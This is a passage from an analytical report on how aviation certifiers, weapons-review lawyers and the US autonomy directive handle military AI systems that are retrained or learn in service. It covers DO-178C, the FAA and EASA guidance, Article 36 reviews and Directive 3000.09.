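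Durand and colleagues want to reduce this burden by testing mostly where failures are likely. Their method treats the model as a black box and searches for bad conditions. It then corrects for having tested those conditions too often. If p(x) is how often condition x occurs in service and q(x) is how often the testers choose it, the estimated failure probability after n tests is

P ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

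where f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If fog occurs in 1% of approaches but makes up half the tests, each failure in fog counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The answer is only as good as p(x), which the applicant has to supply in advance. An airline can estimate how often its pilots will land in fog, whereas an air force has much less idea what it will meet in the next war. And since retraining can move the failures elsewhere, a search that worked on the old version may look in the wrong places on the new one.

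### The low-criticality route

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way for some learned systems to meet the existing rules without new theory. They place training outside the software process, at the level of the whole system. Software engineers then treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, because its arithmetic is precise enough to turn directly into code. A supplement to DO-178C for developers who design software as mathematical models already allows something similar.

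Level D is easier for a neural network to meet because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. The developer does not have to trace individual weights or measure how much of the code the tests ran. The developer must still write high-level requirements in ordinary language, such as how often the network must detect a runway and in what conditions, and test the finished program against them with both normal and abnormal inputs. Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed the Level D objectives and concluded that standard methods could satisfy all that applied.

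The argument depends on several assumptions. The network learns from labelled examples during development and does not change in operation. Conventional parts of the system, such as the operating system and drivers, follow DO-178C as usual. Dmitriev and colleagues exclude adaptive systems because these would add "another layer of substantial complexity", and leave them, along with higher levels of criticality, for future work.

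This reasoning is sound, but it works because Level D requires so little. The network is no easier to understand, and it would fail the tracing objectives at Level C. Even so, Level D may cover more military drone software than the word "minor" suggests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, considers that Level D may be appropriate on small uncrewed aircraft even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. For a reconnaissance drone flying over empty country, that could include much of the flight software.

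A low criticality level for flight is not evidence that a weapon is harmless. A drone may still fly perfectly when its target classifier mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, so an airworthiness engineer could reasonably give that classifier a low level. It would be a serious error to apply that judgement to the decision to fire.

Field retraining can fit within the low-criticality route if each new version becomes a new baseline and passes the tests again. Dmitriev and colleagues find that the objectives for configuration management apply to any kind of data and are achievable for learned systems at every level. Developers mainly have to keep track of much larger datasets than they are used to. Durand and colleagues would archive at least the network's structure, its weights and a separate test set that the developers have never seen.

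### What online learning breaks

Ordinary flight software changes some of its internal values too. An autopilot may add up past errors, and a navigation program constantly revises its estimate of the aircraft's position. Certifiers can accept this because the requirements specify how these values may change and what the software must do with them. An adaptive gain with fixed limits, like the rocket controller's, is a harder case of the same kind. But nobody knows how to write requirements that cover every set of weights a large network might reach by training in flight.

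Online learning leaves configuration management without a stable baseline, because aircraft with identical code can end up with different weights, just as adaptive controllers can end up with different gains. Logging every update would let investigators reconstruct what happened, but it wouldn't make the updates approved changes, because someone must assess a change before it takes effect. Change impact analysis becomes impossible because it also requires that prior assessment. Test results cover only the version that left the factory, and Durand and colleagues exclude online learning from their framework because the aircraft would be running an unverified model.

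These problems were known before deep learning reached aviation. In a 2015 study for NASA, *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues at the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the research firm SIFT surveyed adaptive control and AI methods proposed for civil aircraft and examined the obstacles to certifying each one. They observed that civil certification assumes that developers completely specify a system's correct behaviour and verify it before operation.

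That idea has to change for an online learner. One option is to verify the learning process in advance, by proving that no permitted sequence of data could lead to unsafe behaviour. Stability proofs for adaptive controllers attempt this, but they hold only if the aircraft matches the equations. Another option is to do part of the verification in service, by checking the system as it changes. The FAA described much the same choice nine years later, writing that assurance would have to be part of either the learning process or the operating environment.

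### The FAA has put learning systems off

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, separates "learned" from "learning" AI. Learned AI is frozen in operation, while learning AI changes in the operating environment. Some experts call these "off-line" and "on-line" learning, but the FAA did not adopt those names because readers might think of an internet connection.

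Under the FAA's roadmap, manufacturers may collect data in service, retrain a learned model and send out an updated version, but each version must go through safety assurance. The FAA recognises that this limits how often they can update and wants future methods to include proportionate checks for revisions. It expects existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, though existing software guidance is not. Vidot and colleagues reached the same conclusion for Europe, assuming that all learning takes place before installation.

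Civil aviation has already accepted some products of machine learning on these terms. The FAA's example is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of possible collisions. Developers used machine learning to produce its weighted risk models, which replaced logic engineers had designed around particular scenarios.

Learning AI may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or recurrent certification. The FAA calls it a lower priority that needs more research before focused work can begin, and expected it to remain at the "discovery" stage for more than three years, beyond July 2027. The roadmap postpones approval without promising it, but contains no permanent ban.

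The FAA and NASA are also studying a more general way to argue that a system is safe, without tracing each line of code to a requirement. The developer would have to establish three "overarching properties". Intent means the specified behaviour is what people actually want, correctness means the product behaves as specified, and innocuity means anything else the product does is harmless. The FAA regards innocuity as the largest challenge for AI, since a trained network may have behaviours that nobody specified or noticed. Learning in service could add more such behaviours after the safety argument was complete.

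### Europe's concept paper and draft rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published more detailed guidance in March 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. It extends conventional software assurance with a process it calls learning assurance. Developers have to show that their data represent the conditions of use, that the model works on data it has not seen, and that it is robust in foreseeable conditions. In this W-shaped process, they first train and verify a model, then build the verified model into the aircraft's software or hardware and verify the result again.

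EASA also limits how critical a learned component's function can be. It will initially accept no models trained on labelled examples at Levels A or B. It will accept models trained on unlabelled data only at Level D, partly because methods for predicting their performance on new data are less mature. This second limit would matter for learning on board, where correct labels are rarely available. Even if EASA allowed models to learn in flight, a network that learned from unlabelled camera images could perform only a low-criticality function under the present limits.

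EASA's first guidance, in 2021, applied to models frozen at approval and excluded online learning. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present, and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Its announcement does not mention learning in service. The wider scope does not show that EASA is ready to approve systems that continue training in the air, because a developer can use reinforcement learning to train a controller in a simulator and then fix its weights before the first flight.

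The concept paper is not binding, but EASA has begun to turn it into rules. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the concept paper's second issue, so the proposal starts from the narrower guidance of 2024. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA still had to respond to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

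### The industry standard

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to fill many of the gaps in DO-178C. Their progress report, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In an annual report published that month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development.

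The FAA describes this as a standard for learned AI and expects that other kinds of learning may need their own standards. Its publication would therefore help programmes that retrain their models on the ground and release them one version at a time, but it would help much less with updating models in flight.

The Department of Defense can base an airworthiness approval on a civil certificate, but there is no established civil route for certifying online learning. A military programme would have to build its own safety case and find an official willing to accept the remaining risk. The FAA recommends gaining early experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones, where the public tolerates more risk than on an airliner. Armed forces have plenty of both and can restrict flights to an empty range, which would make a first trial easier to approve. However, an aircraft that learned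 only there would learn little about the places where the force meant to use it.

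## Legal review of weapons that change after approval

An aircraft can be safe to fly and still carry a weapon that no force could lawfully use. Government lawyers check whether a weapon is lawful in the weapons review, which they normally finish before the weapon enters service. If the weapon then learns, they face the same problem as aviation certifiers but with far less guidance. Aviation standards detail how engineers must assess a change and which tests they must repeat, while the treaty rule on weapons reviews is a single sentence that does not mention later changes.

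### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A means of warfare is equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack without being a weapon itself, such as a laser designator. A method is a way of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, stresses that the review must cover every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law as well as international humanitarian law, which regulates the conduct of war.

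The treaty binds more than 170 states. Buchan knows of only two non-party states that carry out reviews, the United States and Israel. The US government treats its reviews as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Article 36 does reflect customary law. Buchan takes the middle position that the customary duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law obliges every state to review a weapon before fielding it, but not to begin the review while the weapon is still under study or to check the weapon against other branches of law. Both views require a review before use, which is a problem if the weapon will keep changing.

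Few states seem to comply. In 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote on its legal blog that more than 100 states had developed or acquired weapons in the previous year, and that it knew of formal review procedures in fewer than 20. The true number may be higher because states usually keep their reviews secret. Buchan was still relying on a 2019 figure seven years later. Some governments have begun to compare procedures. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records a March 2025 meeting in Geneva, the third in a series, where officials presented their national practice.

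Article 36 does not prescribe a review procedure or test method. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes the procedure used in the UK. Military lawyers review a project when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying particular equipment, and when the finished equipment enters service. They receive the trial results, including live firing and computer modelling, and check with the procurement team that they have understood the technology. A second lawyer has to sign the advice. The document does not specify how many trials are enough.

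British lawyers also review software that processes target data, so they would have to review a language model that ranks targets for headquarters staff. US policy requires legal review only for weapons and weapon systems, so it would cover the same model only if the model counted as an integral part of one.

### Predicting a weapon's effects

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. A rifle is not unlawful just because a soldier could use it to murder a prisoner. Reviewers must therefore predict what will happen when trained troops use the weapon as intended, and if they cannot foresee its effects, they cannot judge whether it is lawful.

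For conventional weapons, the forecast is fairly simple. Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, outlines the usual steps in *A Functional Approach* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. If not, they ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, and they may then apply any stricter national policy. They normally leave commanders to apply the targeting rules, which require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions.

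A weapon that selects its own targets takes over part of the commander's job, so its reviewers have to examine whether the software can follow the targeting rules. Copeland proposes that, for each function, reviewers identify the rule that applies and the standard the system must meet, then have it tested in realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactics. They may find that the system performs a function lawfully in one setting but not in another. Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. Lawyers could approve it with a checklist that keeps it out of the conditions in which it fails.

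There is no agreed maximum error rate for a weapon to pass legal review. For human soldiers, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a standard of "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, and some states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty". Lawyers disagree about whether a machine should match a trained operator or do better. The ICRC wrote in 2019 that humanitarian law does not clearly set a minimum level of predictability. If the original review never set an acceptable error rate, the reviewer of a later update has no agreed figure to compare the new version with.

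Buchan lists several reasons why even lawyers who work closely with engineers may fail to foresee what an AI system will do. Without an explanation of how the system works, a good test record may reflect "more luck than judgement". Its training data may be incomplete or biased, and it may acquire new behaviour by learning in service. An enemy may also tamper with the system or disguise a school bus as a military transport. Buchan says the technical experts must satisfy the lawyers. If they cannot, the lawyers may restrict the system to defence or to stable environments, require direct human control throughout, or refuse approval.

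### Whether any learning voids the review

On the strictest view, a learning weapon loses its approval as soon as it learns. The ICRC warned in its 2019 post that if a system changes its functioning after activation, an earlier review would in effect "become invalid upon its deployment". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a registry for military AI systems, applies the same reasoning to field retraining and other model updates. If an update changes the system's behaviour, the state should review the system again because the version in use is no longer the one it reviewed.

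Kwik (2025) argues in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that the concern is valid but often overstated, because modifying individual weights does not fundamentally alter how an algorithm behaves. That is true of most single weights, but a training run changes many at once, and Wood and Hamilton's warning that small changes to the data can shift behaviour significantly also applies here. The number of altered weights is therefore a poor guide to whether a lawyer should be concerned.

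A rule that any learning voids the legal review would be easy to apply, since a technician can check whether a model file has changed. But it would effectively ban online learning in weapons, because each change would take effect before a lawyer could review it. It would also treat a classifier that had become slightly better at recognising ambulances the same as one that had started to classify them as targets.

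States use looser tests for other equipment. Britain reviews a system again after any change in its "use or capability". Belgium, according to another ICRC post, reviews an existing weapon if a modification changes its function. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, which he thinks reviewers must judge case by case. Under this test, lawyers must review software again if it was built to defend a state's own networks and gains the ability to pursue attackers into theirs, but they need not review an AI-enabled drone again if engineers make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. He concludes that AI weapons do not need continuous review throughout their lives, contrary to what some states and scholars have suggested.

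Buchan's test fits the wording of Article 36 well, since a trivial change does not make a weapon new. But in both his examples, people chose the change and knew roughly what it would do. When a model retrains, nobody knows whether the change is material until someone has tested the new version, and those tests provide much of the evidence that a full review would need. A force that skips the legal opinion after a minor update therefore still has to do the testing that shows the update was minor.

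A weapon can also count as new if it doesn't learn. Project Maven, which the US military started as a tool for analysing video, became a targeting tool after its operators experimented with it. Assaad and Dorsey argue that this kind of change takes a system outside its original assessment and requires a new review. Buchan would also require a review when the law changes. If a state accepted a new treaty on autonomous weapons, it would have to review its existing autonomous weapons against the treaty.

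### Reviewing the limits on learning

Lawyers could instead review what the system is able to learn, and treat any change within those limits as already covered. Write R for all the behaviours the weapon could reach before its next review, and L for the behaviours that would be lawful in its expected use. The approval holds as long as

R ⊆ L

meaning that every behaviour in R is also in L. A single review before fielding would have to cover the weapon's whole life. The reviewers would need to anticipate everything the weapon might encounter, how its software would respond and whether each result was lawful. For anything but a tightly constrained system, this is probably impossible.

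Some legal scholars have proposed a less demanding approach, in which each review covers the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it might reasonably learn before the next review. A force can narrow the range of behaviour each review must cover by restricting the learning or scheduling reviews closer together. This approach also addresses the objection that reviewing weapons after fielding discovers unlawful use, whereas Article 36 is supposed to prevent it. Reviewers assess possible changes before they occur, so the weapon never operates in an unreviewed state. However, the learning process and the review schedule have to be compatible. A system that could learn to misidentify ambulances within a day would need daily reviews or a restriction that prevented such learning.

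The same scholars distinguish between a weapon that optimises its approved function and one that modifies it. Learning to aim ahead of a moving vehicle is optimisation, which needs no new review as long as the risk to civilians has not grown. If a weapon learns to engage targets closer to civilians than the reviewers expected, that is a modification and it needs a new review, even if the change makes the weapon more likely to destroy its target.

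The distinction is sensible but harder to apply than the examples suggest. If the weapon aims ahead of a vehicle and misses, the shot lands further along the road, perhaps at a junction that was previously out of danger. Engineers who train a system to recognise civilians better may also make it worse at something else, through catastrophic forgetting. Reviewers therefore cannot tell whether a change is an optimisation from its intended effect alone.

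The limits also have to apply to behaviour. The X-15's controller destroyed the aircraft while its gains were within their permitted range, and a limit on how far a classifier's weights may move would give a lawyer even less assurance. Limits on where the weapon may fly, how long it may search and which munition it carries are easier to assess, because ordinary software can enforce them whatever the model learns. A minimum distance from civilians is harder to assess, because the weapon must first detect the civilians, and the component that detects them may be the one that is learning.

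### Repeating the review in service

Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, assumes that some failures will appear only in service. He describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from a particular angle, causes the recognition model to err. The testers had included the region's clothing but not that angle. In the second, officers under pressure write urgent prompts to a language model that helps them analyse targets, which leads the model to favour speed over accuracy. After a month, a non-governmental organisation reveals in a report that many of the approved targets were civilian.

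Neither system changed during the month. Both already had their flaws when the lawyers approved them, so freezing the models would not have helped, and a rule requiring a new review after a modification would not have applied. Kwik calls an actual change in the system or its surroundings a factual transformation, and a change in what people know about the system an epistemic one. He argues that either should be grounds for reopening a review.

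Kwik proposes an iterative review. The original approval is provisional and records what the reviewers reasonably believed at the time. The force then collects data from every deployment instead of waiting for complaints, and the lawyers revise their assessment as soon as the data warrant it. In the drone case, they might ban the drones from regions where people commonly wear such patterns. In the language model's case, Kwik thinks it would be reasonable to withdraw approval. Officers could stop writing urgent prompts, but a model that responds to urgency might also respond to other moods.

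Australia's revised guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole lives. Copeland describes a "governance stage" in which reviewers monitor whether a weapon remains lawful while it is in service. In March 2024, he expected the armed forces to try out the new functional analysis over the next 12 to 24 months. Buchan considers Australia's approach, among others, more than Article 36 requires. Kwik agrees with Buchan about the present law. He presents iterative review as good practice but concedes that a continuing duty is difficult to derive from a treaty that mentions only study, development, acquisition and adoption.

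Kwik also concedes that an institution would probably take longer than a month to revise its review, so civilians would stay at risk in both of his cases. He therefore wants units to watch for errors themselves, share reports with one another and pass them up the chain of command. To see why sharing matters, suppose the clothing error occurs in one engagement in 200, and each of ten platoons carries out 50 engagements. The chance that a given platoon sees the error at least twice is about 3%, so most commanders would see nothing or dismiss a single accident. Across all ten platoons, the chance of at least two errors is about 71%.

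Pooling works because every drone runs the same model. If each drone had learned separately for a month, ten reports might describe ten different faults, and an absence of reports from one unit would be little evidence about the next. Iterative review therefore suits frozen models and field retraining better than online learning, where it is most needed. Iterative review also depends on someone finding out who died in each strike. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that US forces often gathered incomplete data after strikes. He adds that most assessments concentrate on whether the attack achieved its military aim. A review that relied on those records could keep confirming an approval because nobody had counted the civilian deaths.

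### Advisers inside defence firms

Wood and Hamilton focus on the period before a new version reaches the lawyers. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to give advice whenever the company wants it, so that review runs alongside development instead of starting when the product is ready. They argue that this would speed up reviews without extra oversight, though they do not present it as a complete solution.

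Britain already does part of this. Its reviewing lawyers stay in constant contact with procurement teams so that they can raise concerns before the ministry has wasted much money. The argument for placing legal advisers inside the companies as well is that much of the evidence is there. *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, points out that manufacturers may hold extensive performance data that a review could use, but that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent them from sharing it. An adviser based at the manufacturer would at least know which data to request.

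The arrangement works best for field retraining, if the company that built the model also retrains it. The adviser could see which new images the engineers had added and warn them that the test set contained no civilian vehicles of the same type. For online learning, the adviser could help design the limits but would be absent when the weapon changed. A lawyer who has spent a year helping a company with a design may also find it hard to reject, so someone else should sign the review. Because firms would choose when to take advice, those that need it most could decline it.

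### Tyres on tanks

In May 2025, lawyers and engineers at a symposium on the future of warfare worked through a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, so the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognise the tanks as military targets. The force using the weapons wants a software update within hours. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, discuss the case in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* and ask when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics should require a new legal review.

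Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. The Army's regulation has a higher threshold for changes by troops. According to McKee and Colclough, such a change voids the earlier legal opinion if it substantially alters the system's purpose or expected effects. The tests discussed above give different answers for a model retrained on pictures of tanks with tyres.

| Test | Change that requires a new review | Likely result for the tyre update |
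|---|---|---|
| Britain | Any change in use or capability | Review, because the weapon can now attack tanks it used to miss |
| Belgium | A modification that alters the weapon's function | Probably no review, because it still finds and attacks tanks |
| US Army | A substantial change by soldiers to intended use or anticipated effects | Depends on whether the risk to civilians has risen |
| Buchan | A material change | Open to argument |

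A weapon retrained on a few hundred pictures of tanks covered in tyres is still meant to destroy tanks, but its effects may have changed. The model could learn to treat tyres as a sign of a tank and begin to attack farm trailers and breakdown lorries. The weapon would then endanger people whom the original reviewers considered safe, and it should count as new under any test that gives weight to effects. If its errors on civilian vehicles have not increased, the case for treating it as the same weapon is strong.

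A quicker fix, which involves no learning, would be for technicians to lower the confidence score required for an attack, so that the weapon attacks objects it is less sure are tanks. The weights would stay the same and the file would pass an identity check, but the weapon would need less evidence to fire at any object it sees. Lowering the threshold deserves a legal review at least as much as retraining does.

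In the US Army, the National Security Law Division in the office of the Judge Advocate General, the service's senior lawyer, has the authority to approve a substantial change. The Judge Advocate General can also designate other offices to do this for particular systems. McKee and Colclough call this centralised process "a single point of failure" that cannot keep up with innovation at the front. The change might also need a new senior review under Directive 3000.09, which has its own criteria for when one is required. In Britain, lawyers can review an urgent battlefield change orally and follow with fuller written advice.

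Article 36 does not require headquarters to make the decision. Buchan accepts that a battlefield commander could conduct a review, probably with the legal adviser that states must make available under another article of the Protocol. But he doubts that the two would have the technical knowledge to assess a complex AI system, or the expertise to check it against every relevant branch of law.

McKee and Colclough suggest three reforms. Unit lawyers could write preliminary reviews and send them up for final approval, with more authority delegated to lower levels during combat operations. Headquarters could approve a base system and let lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it. Or the central office could set up a fast-track board, with AI software to help sort requests. The base-system approach looks the most useful for retraining, because central reviewers could specify in advance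 which error rates the theatre lawyers must check. A fast-track board would shorten the queue, but lawyers would still have to wait for the tests.

Evidence is the harder problem. Within a few hours, a unit could have some drone footage of tanks disguised with tyres, the retrained model and its score on the old test set. Testers could use these to check whether the model now finds the disguised tanks and still recognises ordinary ones, but they would learn much less about how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks. Suppose the original model made that mistake with one civilian vehicle in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the new model does no worse, testers would need about 3,000 independent images of civilian vehicles if it made no errors, and more if it made any. The images would also have to include the vehicles it is most likely to confuse with a disguised tank, such as trailers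 loaded with tyres. An old test set may contain hardly any of these, even if it has thousands of cars.

An adviser with only this evidence could still recommend conditions for using the update. The unit might use it at once where there is no civilian traffic, or have an operator confirm each target, while testers at home collect the missing images. Such conditions fit Article 36, under which states must determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in some or all circumstances. But they would slow the weapon down, and an operator looking at the same poor image may simply agree with the model. If drones learned about the tyres by themselves in flight, the adviser would have no chance to set conditions for the new version.

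### Whether constant review is workable

The main objection to repeated review is the workload. In 2016 the British review team had one lawyer each from the navy, the army and the air force. A force that retrained ten learning systems weekly would produce 520 versions a year. If each version needed two signatures, three lawyers would have to sign about 350 reviews apiece, or more than one every working day. Most countries have no known review team. If few states could meet a requirement for repeated review, the rest might sign reviews without reading them, or stop updating weapons with known faults.

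Buchan replies that the law does not require a new review after every change, only after material ones. This reduces the number of legal opinions, but testing is still needed to identify the material changes. Kwik accepts that iterative review would be a heavy burden, especially for poorer states, and recommends it to those that can manage it. He suggests that governments require manufacturers to build monitoring into their products.

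Pump Court Chambers, whose barristers offer legal advice to arms manufacturers, argues that good records can make each review short. If a developer logs what changed between versions and supplies test results with every update, the state does not have to repeat the whole review. The barristers have a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound for conventional software. It is weaker for a neural network, because a log of new training images and test scores cannot show which behaviours the update left unchanged.

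Automation could take over some of the checking. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes tying each approval to a recorded state of the model, verifying that state repeatedly and revoking the approval after any unauthorised learning. This would detect unauthorised changes with little work from lawyers, but it would not establish whether an authorised change was lawful. A check on the weights alone would also miss changes in behaviour caused by an agent's saved notes. Other researchers have proposed weapons that report their own learning, so that users know when a new review may be due. These reports are reliable only if the tests behind them are. A model that misclassifies trailers as tanks will record attacks on them as successes unless someone else examines what it hit.

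Lawyers could also set the test conditions once and read only the results that fall outside them, which amounts to approving some changes in advance. Or a force could combine several weeks of changes into one update with one review. That would be the easiest way to reduce the workload, but in the tyre scenario it would leave the weapon unable to recognise the enemy's tanks until the next release.

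## The US directive on autonomous weapons

In the United States, a retrained weapon can pass its legal review and still need a policy decision before troops may use it. Directive 3000.09 governs that decision. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks signed the latest published version in January 2023. Both versions regulate changes made after testing, but neither has a rule specifically for weapons that change themselves.

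The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose its own targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen. A missile that a crew fires at a particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous. The missile is autonomous if the crew sends it to look for any tank of a certain model, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

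The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon in a senior review before formal development. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The directive exempts three kinds of system from these reviews: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or drones by attacking equipment rather than people; and non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that act only on equipment.

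An exempt weapon still has to pass the tests in Section 3 of the directive. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause does not cover those tests. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 clause dropped that restriction, although another part of the directive still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of weapons.

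### Tests after a change

Section 3 covers changes to a weapon after initial operational testing, the first full set of trials in realistic conditions. Testers must confirm that these changes have not degraded the weapon's critical safety features. They also look for new operating states and study how the weapon behaves in each. A change to the state transition matrix, which describes how the weapon can move between states, may require new operational trials of the whole system.

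The 2012 directive already contained most of this, but the later version changed the wording and added three requirements.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Software after a change | A regression test, automated where feasible | The best methods the department has, automated where feasible |
| What the test must identify | New operating states and changes to the state transition matrix | New operating states and other relevant changes |
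| New or revised operating state | Integrated testing | "Appropriate and tailored" testing, as the test director decides |
| Reprogramming | No rule | Testers must confirm that people can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data |
| Monitoring | No general duty | The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes that call for more tests |
| Modified version of an approved weapon | No separate rule | A new senior review if it differs substantially |

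The older wording is stricter because it required a regression test after every change. But an old test set can miss new faults in a retrained model, as in the tyre scenario. The 2023 phrase "best-available DoD means and methods" allows an adversarial search for failures, but a programme could also argue that a few simulations were the best available.

The 2023 version gives more discretion to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic trials across the services. It provides that, "as directed by" this official, system data will be collected and further changes will undergo appropriate testing. The phrase could mean that a change needs testing only if the director orders it, or it could apply only to the data collection, in which case changes need testing regardless. Elsewhere the directive requires the services to test any changes after the initial trials, which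 supports the second reading.

The directive requires quick reprogramming at two stages. Testers must confirm that people can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new input data, and before fielding, senior reviewers must verify that this is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon that nobody could retrain would fail, even if it had performed perfectly in its trials. The requirement fits field retraining well, but it does not authorise online learning, which could even undo such corrections. For example, engineers might teach a munition to ignore farm trailers, only for it to relearn the mistake from the same images on its next flight.

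The Department of Defense set no deadline in hours or days for the reprogramming or for the tests that follow. A programme could retrain its model overnight, spend two months testing the result and still comply.

### What counts as an operating state

The glossary defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", where a vector is a list of numbers. The definition dates from 2012, before neural networks were widely used to recognise images, and has not changed. It is unclear how it applies to a weapon that keeps learning.

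One example is a patrol munition, an armed drone that circles an assigned area, attacks any armoured vehicle its camera recognises and flies home if it finds none. Its five modes might have this state transition matrix, with the current mode on the left and the next mode along the top.

| | Transit | Search | Track | Attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | Yes | No | No | Yes |
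| Search | No | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | No | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | No | – | Yes |
| Return | No | No | No | No | – |

If a programmer accidentally allowed the munition to go straight from searching to attacking, one "No" would become a "Yes". Testers could see the change and would have good reason to repeat the trials.

Suppose the munition updates its target classifier on board every ten minutes, using the vehicles it has just detected. A six-hour patrol produces 36 sets of weights, and 40 such patrols a day produce 1,440. The table stays the same throughout, but the weights determine what the munition classifies as an armoured vehicle, and therefore when it moves from tracking to attacking.

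If weights are part of the operating state, each of the 1,440 updates creates a new state that needs tests. The wording supports this reading, since a model's weights are literally a vector, and so does the rule's purpose, which is to find out how the changed weapon behaves. No test team could examine a new version every ten minutes in flight, so the munition would have to stop learning or save its updates until they could be tested after landing. The directive doesn't mention online learning, but this reading would in effect ban it in weapons.

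The test director could soften this by accepting an automatic on-board test as "tailored" testing. The munition would try each new set of weights on stored images and discard any set that did badly. The test would have to miss very few dangerous updates. Suppose 10 of the day's 1,440 updates were dangerous and the test caught each with a probability of 95%. The chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

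Counting weights as part of the state creates two problems. First, the matrix would be too large to write out for a real network. Even a toy classifier with 20 weights, each either 0 or 1, has about a million possible states, so its matrix would have about a trillion entries. Second, fuel level and position also reflect the status of the system. If every value of every variable made a new state, any drone would enter one each second without learning anything. The drafters can hardly have meant that, and the matrix makes sense only if engineers group the values into a manageable number of modes.

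But if an operating state is just a mode, such as searching, tracking or attacking, none of the 1,440 updates creates a new one. The rule on new operating states would then never apply to the munition's learning, however much its choice of targets changed, even if it learned to attack farm trailers.

The programme would still have to test "any further changes to the system", but it could argue that there had been none, because the officials approved a munition with a learning routine and the routine is running as designed. Even if that argument failed, the tests would need only to show that critical safety features are intact, and the directive does not define these. They surely include the command to abort an attack. It is less clear whether they include the ability to tell a trailer from a tank, although the directive's stated aim of preventing unintended engagements suggests that they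 should.

Testers could avoid both extremes by defining states in terms of behaviour. Write p(x) for the probability that the munition goes from tracking to attacking when object x is in view. An update would create a revised state if, for any kind of object,

|p_new(x) − p_approved(x)| > d(x)

where d(x) is a tolerance that testers set in advance. They might ignore a rise from 90% to 93% for tanks but act on a rise from 0.1% to 1% for civilian lorries. This seems to fit the directive, which describes the matrix as characterising the system's "ability" to change states and does not restrict it to yes or no. However, testers would have to choose the tolerances and list the objects, and they could not tell whether an update had crossed the line without testing it. They would also need thousands of images to measure a probability as low as 0.1%.

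The text is unclear about which interpretation is right. In practice, the test director, who oversees the standards for testing changes, would probably decide.

### When a changed weapon needs a new senior review

A changed version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review before formal development and another before fielding if the changes take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. This happens when its algorithms, its intended missions, operating environments or targets, or the countermeasures its developers expect from an enemy "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon.

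The list sensibly covers changes that tests based only on software would miss. If an enemy starts putting tyres on tanks, the expected countermeasures have changed, so a weapon may need a new review even if its model is frozen. But three of the five items concern what people intend, and the patrol munition's intended targets are still armoured vehicles after it has learned to attack trailers. Only the item on algorithms clearly covers a change in the weapon itself, and the directive does not specify whether an algorithm is the program code, which stays the same, or the trained model.

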